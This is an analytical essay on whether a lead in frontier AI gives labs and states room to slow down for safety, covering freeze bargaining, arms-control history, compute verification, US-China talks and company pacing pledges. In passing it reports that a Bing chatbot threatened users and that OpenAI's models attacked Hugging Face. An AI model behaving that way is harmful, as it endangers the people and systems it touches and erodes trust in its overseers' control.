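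The last part of the argument is that the follower has more to gain from a freeze. Anthropic reports that executives at top Chinese labs worry about falling further behind for lack of compute, and if they're right, a freeze would help China. The next table uses invented numbers. The leader is nine months ahead, and each side values a month of lead at 1 and the freeze's reduction in the shared hazard at 8.

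| What both sides expect without a freeze | Leader's gain from a freeze | Follower's gain from a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| The lead grows to 18 months | 8 − 9 = −1 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| The lead stays at 9 months | 8 | 8 |
| The lead shrinks to 3 months | 8 + 6 = 14 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

How much each side values a freeze depends here on how it expects the lead to change, not on the lead's current size. A two-month lead that was about to grow to eleven would give the same figures as the first row. A growing lead makes the follower want a freeze and the leader reluctant to accept one. They might still agree, because the follower gains enough to offer the leader something in return, perhaps stricter inspections. They probably won't agree if each expects its own position to improve. For example, if the leader expects its lead to double and the follower expects to draw level, each values the freeze at −1.

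A leader that wanted only a sufficient lead, and already had it, wouldn't mind giving up the growth and would gain the full 8.

### Why a large lead can get in the way

Chinese scholars have noticed that a freeze keeps the follower behind. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) responds to Anthropic's June 2026 call for a coordinated slowdown. It warns that a pause would raise barriers for newcomers and extend Anthropic's advantage, and that a pause based only on agreement among companies could become a "rhetorical tool in state competition". It adds that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. That is too strong as a general rule, since the US and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles in 1972.

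Getting favourable terms is also a different goal from getting an agreement. A leader in a strong bargaining position can ask for more, but the more it asks for, the more likely the follower is to refuse. And a leader that feels safe has less need for a deal.

Even when both sides want a deal, they may take years to settle on one. Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states have to bargain over which agreement to adopt before they can enforce it. Usually several versions would be better for both sides than no deal, but they disagree about which is best, and neither knows the least the other would accept. Each therefore has a reason to bluff and hold out.

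Earlier theorists thought a long future together helped states to cooperate, because cheats had more to lose. Fearon found that it also makes states bargain harder, since they will have to live with the terms for longer. Suppose a state can either accept a deal now that is worth 1 a year to it, or hold out for two years and get a version worth 2 a year. If the agreement will be useful for only the next three years, accepting now gives it 3 and holding out gives it 2. If it will be useful for ten years, accepting now gives it 10 and holding out gives it 16.

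A shared hazard weakens the case for holding out. When a deal would remove the danger, the state in the ten-year example should accept at once if it thinks the chance of a catastrophe without a deal is above about 21% a year. The threshold is lower if the state also counts everything else it would lose in a catastrophe.

The side that expects its position to improve has the most reason to wait. That could be a leader whose lead is growing or a follower that is catching up. If the gap is stable, both sides have less to gain by waiting, whatever its size. Fudan University points out that several generations of AI models could come out while negotiators worked on a pause. By Fearon's reasoning, states should haggle less over terms that will soon be out of date, but they also have less reason to comply with them.

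### Inspections that reveal too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't make a deal, even if both would have kept it. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the Cold War, in the competition between great powers before the Second World War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. To prove that it had disarmed, Iraq had to open its most sensitive sites to inspectors while facing an American government that wanted Saddam Hussein gone.

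A large lead can make inspections riskier for both sides. The leader has more secrets worth stealing, and the weaker follower has more to fear if inspectors learn where its important data centres are or how little it has in reserve. Near parity, each side has less to learn from the other, but the checks must catch cheating sooner, because a few months of it could change who is ahead.

The same problem can affect talks. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument is a good way to persuade Americans to hold talks, but it could make Chinese officials more guarded in them.

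### Three nuclear negotiations

The US negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons when it had a monopoly, when it was far ahead and when the two were roughly level.

In June 1946, the US had about nine atomic bombs and nobody else had any. Its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed at the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The US would give up its bombs only after the system was in place, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs before they set up controls. According to the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the Soviet Union opposed both the continued American monopoly and international inspections on its territory. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own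 bomb in 1949.

The collapse of the Baruch Plan looks like a failure of negotiating from strength, because the United States wanted to keep its advantage until the Soviet Union had accepted inspections and stopped any work on atomic weapons. But David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes how Stalin ordered an all-out atomic programme in August 1945, almost ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Stalin might have rejected a more generous offer too. Relations between the two countries were also getting worse for other reasons.

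A country can accept an agreement even when its rival is far ahead and expects the agreement to prolong that lead. By 1963, the US had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,200, according to Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's *Global Nuclear Weapons Inventories, 1945–2010*. That August, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Senate that limiting tests would help prolong American technological superiority.

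The treaty allowed underground tests, though, because the two sides couldn't agree on how to check a ban on them. Instruments of the time couldn't always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the US wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who suspected the inspectors would be spies, offered no more than three. Both sides also had good reasons for a deal that had nothing to do with the American lead. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October, and people around the world were worried about radioactive fallout.

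In 1967, when the Soviet Union was still behind the US in strategic weapons, President Johnson pressed it to agree to limits, but it delayed. By the time talks began in November 1969, the Soviet Union had about as many long-range land-based missiles as the US. The two countries signed the SALT I agreements in May 1972. One restricted missile defences, and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years, at about 1,700 for the US and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The US accepted the smaller number partly because it had more bombers and more warheads on its missiles.

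Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The freeze didn't limit the number of warheads per missile, which satellites couldn't count, and both sides later added thousands of warheads.

This is some evidence for parity, but satellites that could count missile silos arrived at about the same time. Both governments also wanted to save money and improve relations, and the Soviet Union was worried about China.

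The three cases suggest that the size of the lead mattered less than whether each side could check the deal from outside the other's territory. The 1946 plan needed foreign officials deep inside the Soviet economy, and it failed. The 1963 and 1972 agreements needed no inspectors, and both succeeded, although the United States had a large lead in 1963 and was near parity in 1972.

But three cases prove very little. Suppose a historian lists ten unrelated features, each with an even chance of being present in any given case. There is about a 74% chance that at least one will, by luck, be present in both successes and absent from the failure, and the historian could then write a convincing explanation around it. Nuclear weapons also differ from AI in that governments controlled them and few people could make money from them.

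### What could inspectors check about AI?

An AI agreement could also start with what is visible from outside. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and show up clearly in satellite images. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the US and China cap the computation used in each training run and track chips to verify compliance.

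Suppose a cheat hides 10,000 chips, each able to do 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take them about 290 days, and a run ten times as large would take almost eight years. A small hidden cluster would therefore be slow to train a very large model, but it would also be hard to find. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would use 14 megawatts, less than 1% of the power of the restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues say have already reached China. And as methods improve, a cheat could get the same capability from less computation, so the cap would have to come down over time.

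Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and that the developer keep a detailed record of the training run. Inspectors would then check whether fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the record. If 5% of the chips had worked on a forbidden run, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

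A fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, which eases the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Checking the record still requires repeating parts of the training on computers that both sides trust. China might also distrust any monitoring device in an American chip. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The American lead in chips therefore makes the chips easier for the US to trace but may make China less willing to accept monitoring built into them.

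Some things are much harder to check. An inspector can't count the ideas that make training more efficient, and a researcher can carry them out of the building in their head. Training can also look like serving customers, because the same chips can do both and much of modern training consists of a model producing answers and receiving scores for them. Amodei wants to make pacing commitments verifiable by giving outside evaluators employee-like access. That access could reveal much more than an instrument on a chip, but a government would take a big risk by giving it to a rival's evaluators.

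A complete ban is also easier to verify than a limit on the pace of training. Fudan University says that Anthropic cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that states could verify an AI agreement. Under that treaty, the US and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, so finding a single one after the deadline would have shown that a side was cheating. If both sides may keep training models at a moderate pace, inspectors have to measure that pace.

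Fudan University is sceptical of verification in general. It raises two serious objections, that developers can train AI covertly in private data centres and that there are no agreed standards or independent bodies for checking whether they have stopped. It also argues that a pause couldn't cover the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups that work on AI, but this is less convincing because hardly any of them have enough compute to train a frontier model. An agreement that covered only the biggest data centres would therefore include most frontier development, even though it left out most developers.

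### What have the US and China agreed so far?

The US and Chinese governments have not yet agreed to anything on AI that needs inspectors. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they decided to begin a new round of AI safety talks. Later that month, a Fudan University research centre called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising".

Someone who favours negotiating from strength could point out that this happened a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who said China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. But Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators gave the opposite explanation, that the US wanted talks because it feared China was winning. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. It's hard to tell which side,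 if either, came to the talks from weakness.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and called the talks successful, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry said the latest trade consultations included the first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

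Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that week. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced that the two countries had agreed to establish an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, with another round of talks in November. The White House statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was almost the same but used Trump's term "super intelligence". The White House said Xi had agreed to that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

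Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This fits the argument that the country in the lead feels less need for a deal, although Trump also opposed restrictions on AI for other reasons.

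Before the next meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The meeting went ahead, but Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that big disputes over chips and export controls remained.

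After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. He said competition between the two countries wouldn't affect the agreement. He also said American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but the account doesn't mention a military agreement. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If the new promise covers all major military action, it goes much further, but neither side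 could easily check it, because an observer couldn't tell whether a person had approved each of a weapon's attacks.

The incident channel is easier to set up because neither side has to slow down or reveal its best work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel can come before larger agreements. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the test ban less than seven weeks later, though limits on their missiles took almost nine more years.

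Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs will probably take up much of the discussion. IFP recommends that the US use the AI dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The two governments could start testing ways to count chips and check training records now, while they still disagree about how far ahead the US should be.

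## What have AI leaders done with the leads they have held?

AI companies have sometimes been well ahead of their rivals, and how they behaved then is a rough test of the claim that a lead gives a company time for safety. The strongest evidence for that claim would be a leader that delayed something valuable because it had time to spare, without an accident or a government forcing it to.

### Two leads in 2022

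OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer. Its rivals needed roughly another year after the release to catch up. This largely fits the argument that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety and still stay ahead.

During the same period, though, OpenAI hurried out ChatGPT, which ran on an older model. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had worried that rivals would release chatbots first. Microsoft also put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine weeks before the model's official release, and its replies to some users included threats. OpenAI felt that it was in a close race for products even though it had a long lead in models.

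Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It started offering Claude to customers in March 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and explained in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. So Anthropic held Claude back while it was ahead and released it when others had nearly caught up, by which time it had lost the chance to launch the first popular chatbot.

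### Nine weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too good at hacking to offer to everyone. According to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank IAPS, Anthropic limited the model to a few major technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software first. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, the first public model of the same class.

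Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 3 and 13 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, based the estimate on an index that combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests. Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a known flaw in software into a working attack.

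Anthropic's model was about seven months ahead of the trend in this skill, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it too, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI was probably nearer four months than seven. On these rough figures, Anthropic kept the model from the public for about half of its lead.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding new flaws. The number of serious flaws on public record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*,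 from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

So Anthropic used a lead to give defenders time, and the defenders seem to have used it well. But while Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it kept developing its own models. By 9 June it had Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

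It's hard to say what ended the restriction, because several things could explain the timing. Anthropic said at the launch that Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, which would be a good safety reason for releasing it then. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that the company had filed a draft for its stock-market listing earlier that month, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.5.

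### Delays that a government or an accident forced

The US government soon imposed a delay of its own. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and offer it in restricted tiers.

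These delays show that a government can make close competitors wait at nearly the same time, which limits how much either loses to the other. Neither company chose the delays, so they aren't evidence that a lead makes a company careful.

After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted its researchers' access to it. OpenAI said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. The company therefore probably gave up less by shelving it than it would have by cancelling a product.

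*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI also delayed the launch of its Astra model in September to strengthen safeguards. The delay can't have been very long, because OpenAI had released an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November. The testing firm Artificial Analysis then ranked that version second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the July attack when it delayed the launch, so the delay looks more like caution after an accident than a leader using the extra time its lead gave it.

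### Anthropic postpones a training run

In the best recent example of a leader slowing its own development, Anthropic has postponed *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work from the teams that make its models more capable.

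Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is about half the lead. That is probably the most Anthropic could lose, since it can keep improving and selling its existing models in the meantime.

He also said that the delay didn't follow any specific incident at Anthropic. But in September he had named two things that convinced him AI companies should slow down. One was the Hugging Face attack, an accident at a rival, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

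Commercial pressure doesn't seem to have prevented the delay. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market debut on record on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Reuters, as cited in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay.

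| Model | Estimated lead | What the company held back | For how long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2022–23) | About a year | Release | 7 months | OpenAI finished its safety work |
| Claude (2022–23) | Unclear | Release | About a year | Rivals had nearly caught up |
| Mythos Preview | About 4 months over OpenAI in cyberattack skill | General access | 9 weeks | Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards |
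| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unclear | All access, on government orders | 20 days | The government allowed access again |
| OpenAI's prototype | Unclear | Research use, after an attack | Indefinitely | – |
| Astra | None clear | Launch | Two months or so at most | OpenAI released the model |
| Next Claude | A few months at most | Pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |

These are too few cases to settle the question. The sizes of the leads are mostly outsiders' estimates, but a company acts on what it believes about its rivals at the time. Companies also tend to announce the delays they make but not the ones they decide against, so nobody knows how often a leader had time to spare and didn't use it.

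Still, leaders have voluntarily held back several times. They mostly gave up sales rather than progress, and the table's only voluntary pause in training is much shorter than the one or two extra years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

### What the companies' own rules say about rivals

The largest AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these precautions depend on what rivals do.

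Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, committed it to stop training more capable models if its safety measures weren't good enough. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. Time magazine reported that under the new version, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This makes the argument for a lead part of company policy, because Anthropic promises to slow down only if its leaders think it is ahead.

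OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

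A long lead helps keep these precautions in place. If OpenAI is nine months ahead of a careless competitor, that competitor will need about nine months to release an equally dangerous system and give OpenAI a reason to lower its own standards. If the two are level, the competitor could do so at any time.

But each company decides for itself whether the conditions apply. Anthropic could be three months ahead and conclude that its lead was too small to require a delay. It could also rewrite the policy again.

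OpenAI has also pledged to pause development if a model reaches "critical", the highest risk level in its framework, until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have met that threshold. OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether it had, which shows that a pledge to pause is worth little when only the company can decide whether it applies.

### The July letter and Amodei's plan

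On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

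The letter didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they were worried about how AI was advancing but didn't want a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for tighter export controls to extend the lead over China, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. So Anthropic asked for the longer lead immediately, but for the slowdown only if it became necessary.

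Amodei went further on 12 September and argued that AI companies should slow down now. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives independent experts ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
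- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The claim about commercial advantage depends on the second step, because no company would lose its place if all of them slowed down together.

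The national half depends on slowing China as well. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes a later passage of the essay, in which Amodei says that his proposed restrictions could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". If American companies pace themselves and arrive a year later than they otherwise would, the US lead would grow by six months if the restrictions delay China by 18 months over the same period, but shrink by six months if they delay China by only six.

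This makes the plan more practical than a simple request to slow down. But Amodei wants the lead to grow while the safety work goes on, and he doesn't say when it would be large enough. Parrack's estimates suggest that the US already has enough of a lead to pace itself, at least as long as the controls hold.

### Who agreed and who objected

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He called embedded evaluators "a great idea" and promised "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella also supported the proposal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

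The companies gave up little by agreeing, since none had to slow down unless the others did. Their agreement is consistent with the stag hunt, but agreeing would also suit a company that only wanted to look responsible.

President Trump was much less enthusiastic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes him as blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. He also said that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He thinks the plan would make it harder for the US to win, whether by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the freely downloadable model that everyone else builds on. He says China already leads in freely downloadable models.

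Leavy is probably right that inspections and the power to withdraw a model are hard to combine with free downloads. But he argues as if winning were the only goal. Bauschard asks why the US should expect to stay in control of an AI powerful enough to make every other kind of national strength irrelevant. Building such an AI first would gain the US little if it couldn't control it.

The Chinese telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by saying that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead over it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

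In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but distrusts the plan because every one of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, which was already winning the commercial race. Karpf adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

### What they had carried out by December

Companies have done more about embedded evaluators than about any other part of the plan. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential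 information and ask for delays. Between the two announcements, the White House accord called for independent evaluators.

Karpf had warned in September that such evaluators would be weak. Amodei compared them to the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf replied that those supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thinks AI evaluators will be closer to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there.

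This is a serious objection if the evaluators' job is to stop a company from doing something dangerous. The evaluators could still confirm to rivals that a lab has slowed down, for example that Anthropic has waited until January to start pretraining. But Anthropic can end the evaluators' access, and rivals would have to consider that Anthropic might do so just when it wanted to speed up.

In November, Amodei gave another reason for wanting a lead. He thinks a company that is ahead can do more to pull the others towards better safety practices, in what he calls a "race to the top". For example, when recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. OpenAI also promised to match his commitment on evaluators on the day he made it, which is good evidence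 that this can work.

It is weaker evidence that a company has to be in front to set the example. Amodei himself says the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, and admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the strategy's benefits don't justify this acceleration, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards standards he considers far too low.

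By December, the companies had not agreed on a limit to the speed of development, and neither had the US and China. At the end of November, Amodei was still outlining what an American law might contain. One proposal was a waiting period before a company could use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The aim was to slow the cycle in which each AI helps build a better one.

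Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own as an experiment. Parekh notes that Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, even if six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous AI. On that assumption, 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter either way, because the company's staff and older models could continue the research during the waits.

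However, if Anthropic's research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, even those 84 days would use up nearly all of a three-month lead, unless a law made its rivals wait too.
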